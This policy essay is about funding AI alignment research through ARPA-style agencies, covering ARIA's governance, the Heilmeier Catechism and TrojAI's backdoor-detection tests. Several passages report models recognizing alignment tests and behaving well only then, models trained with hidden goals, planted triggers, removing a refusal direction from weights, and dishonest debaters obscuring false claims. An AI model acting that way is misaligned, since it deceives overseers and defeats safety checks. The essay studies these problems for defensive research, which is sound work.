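ARIA usually appoints a Programme Director for three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to *Term-limited by design* (2026). Fisher says there that "a time limit accelerates your ambition and forces you to be decisive". It gives directors a reason to stop weak projects early and move the money elsewhere. Turnover also brings in new ideas. Gur told MPs that parts of a director's thesis will probably be out of date after three to five years, and this may happen sooner in AI. A manager who will leave in three years also gains little from building up a permanent staff, and a successor can close a failing project without admitting a personal mistake.

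Most of the evidence for these benefits is testimony from people who chose to work under fixed terms, and they may not be typical. The deadline that pushes a manager to act quickly can also leave several programs competing for their attention. Elliott says that DARPA managers start thinking about the next program as soon as they have sold one, because they have only four to six years.

The main drawback is that departing managers take unwritten knowledge with them, such as why they rejected an approach or which team exaggerates its progress. Teams can also lose their only advocate halfway through. ARIA's possible extension helps, because a program that takes four and a half years to design and finish, as ARPA-E's can, fits in a five-year appointment.

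Another remedy is to prepare a successor from the beginning. When David "davidad" Dalrymple handed Safeguarded AI to Nora Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years, she had been its science and technology lead from the start. An agency could give every manager such a deputy, though a successor who helped design the program may be slower to question it.

Short programs worry researchers too. Gardner told Gur that three years may be just long enough to get the equipment working. He replied that a successful program might lead to a second or a third. Clifford thought ARIA would have failed if nobody else wanted to fund the work after three to five years, but Gardner said she was not reassured.

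Clifford's test fits AI safety poorly, though it makes sense for a new medical device. Companies have little interest in paying for a tool that detects hidden behavior, and that may still be true when the program ends. A manager in this field should look for a public body willing to take over the result, and the agency should not treat the lack of a private investor as proof of failure.

Replacing people doesn't prevent an agency from accumulating rules either. Elliott saw DARPA's procedures pile up until they contradicted each other. Somebody would eventually remove many of them, but that could take decades. He would prefer that the agency write down its principles and regularly check its procedures against them.

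### When the manager knows the applicants

Established alignment researchers are a fairly small group. A manager hired from among them will probably have worked with some applicants, argued with others, and perhaps had one as a student. Someone with none of these ties might not know the field well enough to run the program. The agency cannot avoid these conflicts of interest through hiring, so it has to manage them.

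ARIA does not let its directors fund a project if others could see them as having a financial interest in it or competing with it. An AI safety program should also have rules covering friendships and past collaborations, and should specify who decides in the manager's place when the manager steps aside. On a peer-review panel the remaining members can decide, but a program with one manager needs a substitute. The agency could name one before applications open, ideally a manager from another program who understands the research. It could also publish the reasons whenever a manager funds a close colleague or a former employer.

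Applicants may be more varied than the people who attend alignment conferences. The Alignment Project's 800 applications came from 466 institutions, so an open call can bring in many people the manager has never met. That helps only if someone without ties to the established groups reads their proposals carefully.

Pay is a harder problem, because frontier labs pay experienced researchers far more than a public agency can and also offer access to the newest models. An agency can compete by offering authority. Suraj Bramhavar, who runs ARIA's program on cheaper computing for AI, said the post gave him more creative freedom than the start-up he had been running. Researchers who would give up a lab salary to direct a field are unlikely to do so if the job is only to chair a panel, which is another reason not to dilute the manager's powers.

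People hired from AI labs often own shares in them. A manager with shares in Anthropic or OpenAI could gain or lose money from a program that compares how well companies' models resist tampering. Ideally, the manager should sell the shares before starting, but this may not be possible if the company is private. The agency should then exclude the manager from decisions that compare that company with its rivals. If the whole program consists of such comparisons, the agency should hire someone else.

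Fixed terms make the problem worse, because every manager will soon need another job. The most likely employers are the labs and research groups that the program has funded or tested. At a hearing in September 2025, Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP, asked what would stop a Programme Director from joining an organization they had just given £10m. Gur answered that ARIA was still writing its policy, which would require directors to report job talks as soon as they began and to withdraw from decisions involving the possible employer. He hoped to take the policy to a board meeting about four weeks later and did not expect any of the first directors to leave for at least 18 months. The change at Safeguarded AI came about eight months after the hearing.

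An agency should have this rule in place before it hires anyone. It could also ban managers, for a year after they leave, from joining any organization they have funded. That would protect trust in the awards, but it would also put off good candidates in a field with few employers, so the agency might have to pay managers for part of that year.

### ARIA's freedom and its critics

Parliament gave ARIA unusual protection from the pressures that make public funders cautious. Clifford told MPs that the ARIA Act covers the agency's appetite for risk, which helps in dealings with the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. ARIA must still provide value for money, but Parliament intended it to do so by taking large risks for large rewards.

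ARIA also has unusual freedom over its budget. It made one business case to the government and does not need permission for each program. When it needs cash, its finance staff ask its sponsoring department, without discussing the merits of individual programs. Malthouse repeatedly pressed the witnesses on this because, in his experience, officials use such requests to interfere, but Gur and Clifford said this had not happened. An ARPA-style program inside an ordinary ministry would have trouble moving money between projects without a similar arrangement.

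The most disputed of ARIA's freedoms is its exemption from freedom-of-information law, which lets members of the public demand documents from public bodies. When Parliament debated the bill in 2021, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked whether six requests a year would really burden a small agency. The Conservative MP Aaron Bell thought ARIA's research was interesting enough to attract far more, according to Hansard's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Sixth sitting)* (2021).

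Onwurah, who now chairs the Commons science committee, raised the matter again in 2025, pointing out that DARPA has to answer such requests. Clifford replied that ARIA was one of the most transparent organizations of its type and published its work online. For the climate program, ARIA had published even proposals and contracts. He preferred this to having ARIA answer requests but volunteer less information.

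ARIA publishes a lot, but it chooses what to publish and could stop. The documents that matter most in a dispute are often ones an agency would rather keep private, such as a manager's notes on a rejected proposal. DARPA's record suggests that an ARPA-style agency can work under a duty to answer requests for information. The strongest argument for an exemption for AI safety is that some results could help attackers, and a narrow exemption for those results would address that risk.

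MPs at the hearing also questioned how ARIA's funding was distributed among regions. More than half had gone to London and the south-east of England, and 0.8% to the West Midlands. Gur said directors chose the proposals that best served their thesis and that ARIA was now sending directors around the country to meet researchers.

ARIA's funding of American recipients became a bigger issue in 2026. An investigation by Democracy for Sale found that an eighth of ARIA's research funding over two years had gone to US technology firms and venture capital groups, according to an opinion piece on openDemocracy. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reported that, after pressure from members of the House of Lords, Fisher defended the partnerships and said that keeping science firms in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility". Gur had told MPs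 that foreign applicants must show how their work would benefit the UK, and that seven organizations had set up British subsidiaries.

### The chair who joined Anthropic

Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and investor, had chaired ARIA since 2022. He had also advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's AI plan. On September 2, 2026, he announced that he was joining Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA.

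Onwurah wrote to the AI minister two days later. In her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person step aside from certain decisions.

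ARIA and Anthropic both said they had dealt with the problem in advance. An ARIA spokesperson said the sponsoring department had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed safeguards, including that Clifford would recuse himself from any matter where a conflict could arise. ARIA buys AI services from Anthropic and other companies under commercial licenses. Anthropic said Clifford had no part in its commercial discussions with ARIA and could not see them, because ARIA's executives had handled them separately with outside lawyers. Sifted obtained both accounts. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* repeats them and adds that nobody had accused Clifford of impropriety.

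Clifford announced his resignation on September 7, saying he did not want the new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Jones, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. He agreed to stay until November 6 at the government's request while it looked for a successor. Onwurah called his decision the right one but said important questions remained. On the same day, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked the government to publish its assessments (Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

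The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied to Onwurah on September 18. He wrote that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on July 31 and agreed the safeguards in August with the department's most senior civil servant. For the final two months, the department also required ARIA to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards and barred it from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic. McDonald asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts of interest. He did not explain why officials had thought the original safeguards sufficient, or answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious to manage.

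Clifford's power to direct money to Anthropic was probably small, since ARIA's board does not choose programs. But a chair sees confidential information about the agency's plans and helps choose the chief executive, who approves every program. Stepping aside from particular decisions doesn't remove that influence. Even if the safeguards worked, outsiders had no way to check them, and an agency that funds AI safety research needs people to believe its findings about the labs.

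The ban on partnerships also meant that a program needing access to Anthropic's models could not have signed an agreement with the company through ARIA during those two months. Agencies in this field could avoid a repeat by appointing chairs and managers on the condition that their role ends as soon as they accept a job at a frontier lab.

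## Writing the proposal: the Heilmeier Catechism applied to alignment research

A new program manager has to turn an idea into a program thesis, a document that states the goal, the approach and the reasons to expect success. At DARPA the thesis must answer the Heilmeier Catechism, a short list of questions that IARPA also asks applicants for the program manager job. None of the questions covers whether an alignment result would help somebody build a dangerous system.

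### Where the questions came from

George Heilmeier, whose research at the electronics company RCA in the 1960s led to the liquid crystal display, took over DARPA around the start of 1975. In an interview with DARPA (2007), he recalled thinking the agency was too shallow in some areas of science. The director had to sign off on every project before the agency could pay for it, but some earlier directors had stopped reading what they signed. Heilmeier read every order and sent back comments. He and his staff also criticized each other's ideas, and they eventually settled on a fixed set of questions called the Catechism. When asked how many projects had survived it, he replied that a better question was how many had changed.

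According to Heilmeier, AI researchers wrote no reports he could use to judge their progress, and they expected money without proposals. He gave them two military problems: telling Morse code operators apart by the way they tapped the key, and recognizing submarines in recordings of underwater sound. In return, he kept funding their basic research. He thought they did reasonably well on both.

J.C.R. Licklider, who ran DARPA's computing office, was much less happy. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* recounts that in April 1975 he emailed the researchers he funded, worried that DARPA's leaders were giving up basic research for projects the military could use at once. He conceded that most defense officials could not name anything they had gained from more than $50m of AI research. But he also reported that Heilmeier was not yet fully convinced by packet communications, the method of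 sending data that underlies the internet.

Some researchers welcomed clearer criteria. That February, the Stanford AI Lab (1975) had told Licklider that his detailed comments on its proposal made it reasonably clear to its group leaders what they had to do to win support.

Heilmeier originally asked what difference success would make to national security, and whether the applicant had a plan to reduce the risks. The eight questions in DARPA's current *Heilmeier Catechism* don't mention national security or a plan to reduce the risks.

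### The eight questions

Imagine a manager who proposes a program on detecting hidden behavior in AI models, the problem that IARPA took on in TrojAI. DARPA's questions would test the proposal in this order:

1. *What are you trying to do? Articulate your objectives using absolutely no jargon.* People who have a technique but no goal struggle here. "We will advance anomaly detection in neural representations" describes an activity that could go on forever. "We will build a tool that lets a regulator check any company's model for hidden behavior within a week" tells a minister what the money would buy.

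2. *How is it done today, and what are the limits of current practice?* The manager has to know the field, including what companies do in private. It isn't enough to write that existing methods are inadequate. A good answer names the best method and the point where it breaks, for example that it finds most triggers made of a fixed phrase and almost none in which the trigger is a topic.

3. *What is new in your approach?* The manager must also answer "Why do you think it will be successful?" Replying that nobody has tried it is weak, because there is often a good reason why nobody has. The manager should point to something that changed recently, such as a new tool for reading a model's internal activity, and to a small experiment in which it worked.

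4. *Who cares? If you are successful, what difference will it make?* Almost any AI safety proposal can claim that everybody cares. A useful answer names an organization and a decision: testers at AISI would run the detector before a release, and a positive result would give them grounds to ask the company for a delay.

5. *What are the risks?* Applicants like to list harmless ones, such as slow hiring. The serious risk here is that the detector finds only behavior that researchers planted. The manager should admit this and describe an early experiment that would reveal it, which is the risk-reduction plan that Heilmeier used to ask for.

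6. *How much will it cost?* A round number equal to the maximum available suggests that nobody has done the sums. The manager should separate staff from computing, whose price changes quickly, and explain what half the money would achieve.

7. *How long will it take?* "Three years" is weak if the only reason is that the manager's contract lasts three years. A stronger answer works through the steps that have to happen in sequence and asks whether better AI models will make any of them unnecessary.

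8. *What are the mid-term and final "exams" to check for success?* Papers and workshops don't count, since a failing program can produce plenty of both. An exam needs a result that would count as failure. A separate team might plant fifty behaviors, and the detectors would have to find forty of them with few false alarms. The mid-term has to come early enough that the manager can still stop the work and save most of the money. Designing such tests is the hardest part of many programs.

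### Three alignment agendas

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's internal workings instead of judging it only by its output. Some want a complete explanation, while others want tools that help with today's safety problems, even if much of the model remains unexplained. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets out the field's agenda, including the problem of measuring progress.

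*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors, which is to train two systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The judge may be unable to answer the question alone but can still decide which side argued better. The proposal relies on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

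Researchers with theoretical agendas look for mathematics that would apply to any intelligent agent. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, lists several problems, including how an agent can trust a successor that is smarter than itself. Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) sets the goal of proving guarantees about how well a learning agent will serve its user.

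| Question | Interpretability | Debate | Theory of agency and learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? | Clear for near-term tools, less so for complete understanding | Clear: help people judge answers they cannot check | Precise in mathematics, hard to explain without it |
| How is it done today? | Good answer: people read outputs and written reasoning, which are becoming less informative | Good answer: people rate outputs, which fails when the work is too hard for them | Partial answer: today's training comes with no guarantees |
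| What is new, and why will it work? | Working examples on frontier models | Proofs under assumptions, and some experiments | New mathematics, and an argument from history |
| Who cares? | Lab safety teams that already use the tools | Labs and government testers, if it works | Future developers, but no user today |
| What are the risks? | Explanations that sound right and are wrong | A judge who believes a false argument | Definitions that do not describe real systems |
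| How much? | Can be estimated | Can be estimated | Cheap each year, total unknown |
| How long? | 6 to 18 months for current work, unknown for complete understanding | A year or two for experiments, unknown for dependable supervision | Unknown |
| What are the exams? | Find a behavior that others have planted | Compare the judges with experts, while experts can still judge | Prove a stated theorem, whose relevance people dispute |

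### Interpretability after its change of direction

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both now favor work that produces useful results sooner, and DeepMind's reasons are closely related to Heilmeier's last question. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can hopefully name. The team measured how accurately the parts could rebuild the original activity. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew what an improvement meant, and after six months the team had learned little about whether the method would lead to anything useful.

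Tests on practical tasks were more informative. The researchers had predicted that a detector built from sparse autoencoders would handle unfamiliar data better, and it mostly didn't. Although they still found the method useful for discovering things they weren't looking for, they decided it didn't justify the effort the field was putting into it. They had a metric from the beginning but no exam that could have given them a reason to stop.

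Google DeepMind recommends proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where the rate of bad behavior in alignment tests had fallen to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, largely because the model had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with recognizing a test, and when they subtracted it as the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. This is a good answer to "Who cares?", because the company was about to rely on a test that no longer worked.

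Lindsey (2026) gives Anthropic's own account of its shift in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, 2026. Over the past year, the team has moved from trying to understand models fully toward research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic also needs to explain why its models have sometimes misbehaved. These reasons are strong answers to the catechism's questions about current practice and who cares.

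One of the tools shows how the question about risks applies. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a further model to rebuild the activity from that description. If the rebuilding works, the description must carry information about the activity. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its output never mentioned this. But the training does not directly reward true explanations, so a description could help the rebuilding and still mislead a reader. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

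The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers do this practical kind of interpretability. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, including computing, they would cost $15m to $30m a year, which is within the range of an ARPA-style program.

Heilmeier's question about how long the work will take is harder to answer. Amodei, who co-wrote the debate paper and now runs Anthropic, argued in 2025 that interpretability had to succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful, and set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. That goal has a clear date but no clear exam, because nobody can tell whether a tool finds most problems without knowing how many there are. A manager would have to replace "most model problems" with a set of problems that somebody else has planted or confirmed.

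Those who still want complete understanding have a better answer to the last question than their critics might expect. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by an OpenAI researcher, argues that the field already has demanding metrics, such as replacing part of a model with an explanation of it and checking that the model still performs. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest of these metrics, but there is progress on weaker ones. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, sizable components of a model, to explain one simple behavior. OpenAI's team now trains models to use fewer connections, which lets it explain behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts.

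A program manager could work with this by setting a series of increasingly strict metrics and funding teams to meet them in turn. The weak point is the goal. One commenter on the post objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model, so nobody could fully understand it. If that is right, the agenda needs a more limited answer to "What are you trying to do?" than complete understanding.

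### Debate and its missing final exam

Debate has an unusually good answer to "Why do you think it will be successful?", because there is a mathematical argument for it. Suppose an AI system supports an answer with a thousand-step argument that no judge has time to read. Its opponent picks the step it considers weakest, and the system defends that step with a smaller argument. The opponent attacks the weakest part of that, and so on until the dispute is about one small point that the judge can check. The judge has to follow only one path through the argument. Debate's inventors, Irving, Christiano and Amodei, showed that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time can settle a much larger class of problems this way than by checking a single system's proof (in complexity theory, PSPACE instead of NP).

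Experiments support part of this. In the original paper, a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% of the time when two debating agents chose the pixels. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges answered questions about stories that only the debating models could read. They answered 88% correctly with debate, compared with 60% without help.

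The benefit of debate may depend on the judge knowing less than the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the judge could not see the source text, but results were mixed on other tasks. This matters for alignment because a supervisor may have all the documents and still be unable to understand them.

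Debate researchers also openly discuss the risks. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into so many plausible steps that an honest, equally capable opponent cannot find the flawed one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed different rules and proved that under them an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in how likely each step is, and nobody knows how often that holds for real questions.

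*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from AISI, comes close to listing everything that could go wrong. Its argument depends on four claims: the system has become good at debate, skill at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays about as honest after release, and the setting tolerates some errors. A manager could assign teams and a mid-term exam to each claim.

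The agenda can't supply a final exam, because researchers can score a debate only when somebody already knows the answer. The best available substitute is to test debate on the hardest questions that experts can still grade, hide the experts' answers from the judges, and repeat the test as models improve.

### Theory, which fails half the questions

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Soares argues that theory should come first by comparing alignment to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited power could play it perfectly, and later engineers worked on doing the same with limited power. Soares thinks alignment is still at Poe's stage, because nobody could write a program for an aligned superintelligence even with unlimited computing power. This is a strong answer to Heilmeier's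 question about the limits of current practice.

The same history makes the answer to "How long will it take?" discouraging. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI shifted its priority from technical research to policy and communications because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

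Kosoy's agenda is more specific. Its central tool is the regret bound, a theorem that limits how much worse an agent does than the best available strategy. Existing bounds usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world correctly, which is unrealistic because the world is more complicated than anything inside the agent. Kosoy and her collaborators developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. A mid-term exam could be a proof of a particular bound under stated assumptions by a certain date. A final exam would have to test whether the theorem applies to a system somebody has built, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

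Theorists can set short-term targets. PIRAMID, a research group with a team working on learning theory, publishes targets for the next 6 to 12 months and expects to revise some of them. AI models that prove theorems may also shorten the timetable, which is part of Resolution's case for theory. Even with short-term targets and faster proofs, the research would still lack a user. An agency that applied the Catechism strictly would reject these agendas because of their answers about users, time and exams, without learning much about whether the mathematics was good. This is another reason to fund them through open grants judged by mathematicians.

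### What other questionnaires ask

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika give researchers who want to reduce existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) a checklist they can fill in for any paper. In the part on how the work would reduce that risk, researchers describe the hazard it addresses and a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They then tick a box if the findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, if the method relies heavily on human reliability, or if using it would make an AI system less useful and so put its developer at a disadvantage.

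The rest concerns the balance between safety and capabilities. Authors have to explain how the work improves safety more than it improves AI in general, and name a way it might hasten dangerous AI. They also note whether the ability they measure simply rises with general ability, because researchers often mistake general progress for safety progress. If a smarter model automatically scores higher on a safety test, a rising score may show only that models are getting smarter.

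Hendrycks and Mazeika include no questions about cost, duration, current practice or exams, because they wrote for researchers writing papers, not for a funder deciding whether to spend £50m. Applied to the three agendas, their checklist raises different doubts from Heilmeier's questions. Debate relies on a human judge and trains models to be persuasive. Theoretical work would almost always tick the box for strong assumptions. Interpretability can help attackers as well as defenders. Google DeepMind mentions the finding that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request, so someone with access to the weights can remove the refusals.

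Funders tend to ask about the applicant as well as the work. Manifund, a website on which donors choose AI safety projects in public, asks about goals, budget, the team's track record and other money raised. It also asks, "What are the most likely causes and outcomes if this project fails?" This question is more pointed than DARPA's "What are the risks?" because the applicant has to describe the failure. DARPA can leave out the track record at this stage because it approves the program before choosing any teams. Coefficient Giving, in its 2025 call for technical safety research, first asked for only a 300-word outline. A short form attracts people from other fields who wouldn't write a long proposal for a small chance of funding, but few of them can explain current practice, risks and exams in 300 words.

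The closest variant of the Catechism that includes a question about harm comes from ARPA-H (2024), the American health research agency modeled on DARPA. ARPA-H keeps the eight questions and also asks how a program might be misused.

### Objections to the Catechism

The most serious complaint is still Licklider's from 1975, that asking for exams and a date favors research whose next steps are easy to see. Yogesh makes the same point about Google DeepMind's proxy tasks in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, arguing that they undervalue slow research whose payoff nobody can specify in advance. The agencies that use the Catechism don't keep good records of the ideas they rejected, so nobody can measure the loss.

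Google DeepMind replies that long-term progress can usually be broken into shorter steps, and that research with feedback moves faster. It also points out that an exam can test understanding. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Researchers can also test a theory of why a model misbehaves by using it to predict which small change to the model's instructions will stop the misbehavior. This is a good reply for interpretability, including ambitious interpretability, but it doesn't cover the theory of agency.

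Heilmeier's bargain with the AI researchers is the more useful precedent for that. He demanded results on two problems but also kept funding basic research. An agency could reserve perhaps a tenth of an alignment program for work that is exempt from the final exam and chosen by people who understand it. The case for this is stronger now that two of the largest interpretability teams have moved toward quicker results, leaving their earlier long-term work more neglected.

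Another objection is that the questions favor confident proposals. "Why do you think it will be successful?" invites a sales pitch, and the agency can't tell whether a confident answer comes from optimism or knowledge. Joshua Elliott told Statecraft that people at DARPA think they are not taking enough risk if no programs fail. If so, the people who approve proposals should be concerned when one sounds certain to succeed.

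When Heilmeier defended his budget in Congress, he described what had gone badly as well as what had gone well, against the advice of Pentagon staff, and thought this candor won him credibility. A goal that Anthropic set in February 2026 is a good model for a proposal because it committed the company in advance to a date, a test and a level of confidence. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic wanted an internal method of breaking its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that would match everything outside participants had found through its reward scheme. It set a deadline of January 1, 2027, described how it would compare the two, and stated "moderate confidence" because progress in research is hard to predict. It met the goal on October 6 and reported this on October 19. Anthropic judged the result itself, which a public agency shouldn't allow.

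For AI, the most important objection to the Catechism is that it doesn't ask whether the research could advance dangerous capabilities. A manager could raise the subject under "What are the risks?", but applicants usually take that to mean the risk of failure, and in AI the greater danger may come from success. Researchers developed training on human preferences partly as a safety technique. It then helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use, which brought more money into the field and sped it up. People still disagree about whether the safety benefit outweighed the faster progress.

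Proposals should say how much the work would advance AI capabilities, even though DARPA has other ways to review misuse, such as classification and legal checks. A legal check comes after the manager has designed the program, when it is harder to change. Nearly all useful safety research helps capabilities a little, which is a reason to compare the size of the effect between proposals. The harder problem is that applicants have every reason to answer "very little", so somebody else should answer as well.

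### A version for alignment

An agency that funds alignment research should keep DARPA's eight questions and restore Heilmeier's request for a plan to reduce the risks. It should also let a manager leave the final exam blank for the exempt part of the budget. Six more questions would cover what the list leaves out:

- *How likely is the program to succeed, and what early result would change your estimate?* A manager who has written "30%" can stop a failing program without having broken a promise. The agency can also check the estimates over time. Of ten programs at 30%, about three should succeed, and if none do, or all do, its managers are bad judges of their own ideas.

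- *Would a frontier lab do this work anyway, and would it publish the results?* Neglect is one of the conditions for an ARPA-style program, but none of DARPA's questions asks about it directly.

- *Which models does the work need, and who has agreed to provide them?* If the answer is a lab's closed model, only a signed agreement counts.

- *Will the result still hold for a much more capable model, including one that acts to defeat it?* Elliott's replacement of years of work with a language model shows how quickly a method can become obsolete. Safety methods can also fail in another way, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test.

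- *If you can't write the final exam yet, what would you have to learn first?* This gives theorists and advocates of complete interpretability something they can honestly answer. A small grant to find out how to measure the goal may be worth more than a large one to pursue it unmeasured.

- *How could success speed up dangerous capabilities or help an attacker, and who besides you has tried to find out?* The agency should pay one or two researchers with no stake in the program to write their own answer before approval. It should then compare the likely gain in safety with the likely gain in capabilities, and settle which results the teams may publish before it invites proposals. Some answers will themselves be useful to attackers, so the agency should be able to keep them confidential.

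## Turning the goal into tests

The last question in the Catechism is about exams, and many good ideas get stuck on it because their goals can't be measured as stated. "Let a regulator check any company's model for hidden behavior within a week" is a clear goal, but two people could watch the same demonstration and disagree about whether a team had reached it. The manager has to decide what to measure, what to compare it with, how good a result must be at each stage, and which test cases to withhold from the performers.

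### From a goal to numbers

For the regulator's tool, the manager needs to measure both the share of tampered models that a detector catches and its false alarm rate, the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The first metric is useless on its own, because a detector that flags every model catches all the tampered ones. It is usually easiest to fix one rate and measure the other, for instance by finding the share of tampered models a detector catches when it may wrongly flag only 1% of clean ones.

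The performers also need a baseline, a score to beat. The best method available when the program starts is a much better baseline than guessing. The manager should run that method on the program's own test, since published scores come from other tests, often easier ones. In AI the baseline rises during a program, as Joshua Elliott found when language models arrived, so an AI program should give the newest general-purpose model the same task every year and check whether the performers' tools still do better.

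Phase targets then give the manager grounds for a go/no-go decision at each stage. For the regulator's tool, they might look like this:

| Phase | Models under test | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Small open models that react to a fixed phrase | Catch 60%, with 5% false alarms |
| Year 2 | Large open models that react to a phrase or a topic | Catch 75%, with 1% false alarms |
| Year 3 | Large open models, with planting methods the teams have never seen | Catch 75%, with 1% false alarms, in under a week per model |

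The numbers are only an illustration. In the third year the target score stays the same and the test gets harder, because passing a harder test is better evidence that the tool would work outside the program. The first target should be above the baseline, but not so far above it that it excludes the unproven approaches an ARPA-style program exists to try.

Performers need examples to practice on, but they should never see the models the manager will judge them on. A team that has those models will keep adjusting its detector until the score rises, even if nobody means to cheat. The score then measures how well the detector fits those particular models.

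### ACE, where the future marked the exam

IARPA's forecasting tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), is one of the clearest examples. From 2011 to 2015, university-based teams estimated the probability of world events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. IARPA scored every team with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower was better. A team that gave an event an 80% chance scored 0.04 (0.2²) if it happened and 0.64 (0.8²) if it didn't.

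IARPA also ran a control group of forecasters who answered the same questions without any team's methods. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the winning team, writes in *Superforecasting* (2015, with Dan Gardner) that his team beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams. Without the control group, nobody could have told whether a low score came from skill or from easy questions.

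ACE's questions were about future events, so no team could see the answers early, and nobody could seriously dispute them once they arrived. Most research lacks this advantage, so somebody has to build the test and keep the answers secret.

### A separate team to do the measuring

IARPA pays an independent test team to do this. The team measures the performers' results against the program's metrics and does not compete with the performers. In TrojAI, IARPA's program on AI models with planted hidden behavior, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did most of this work, with help from Johns Hopkins, Carnegie Mellon and Sandia National Laboratories. DARPA sometimes does the same. In its ASIST program, Elliott told Statecraft, the team that built the virtual game also designed all the experiments and ran the evaluations.

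One reason to use separate testers is that performers who grade themselves will tend to choose conditions that suit their method. Another is that no performer would do so much work for its rivals. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) counts 19,264 AI models that the testers trained, roughly half of them with planted behavior. The testers also have time to study failures. According to IARPA (2024), they analyze the entries at the end of each round to find out under what conditions the detectors work.

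Besides hiding the test models, NIST ran the detectors itself, on its own machines with no internet connection. Each team uploaded its detector as a packaged program and got back its scores. IARPA wanted an automatic tool, and if teams had received the models, a researcher might have found the planted behavior by hand. Research code usually runs with its author watching, so the teams had to spend time making theirs run unattended.

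A test team of this kind is independent of the performers but not of the program manager, who hires it and whose reputation depends on the results. TrojAI's manager, Kristopher Reese, is the first author of its final report, which he wrote with the performers and testers. An agency that wants an outside evaluation of the whole program has to commission one separately.

### TrojAI's rounds and scores

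IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020, with four teams led by the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. In 2022 IARPA added a second phase that covered more kinds of AI, and it asked the teams to repair tampered models as well as find them. The last rounds were in late 2024.

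The first rounds used models that recognized traffic signs. The testers tampered with a model by adding a small colored shape, called a trigger, to some of the training pictures and changing those pictures' labels, so that the model learned to misread a sign whenever the trigger appeared. Later rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and finally large language models.

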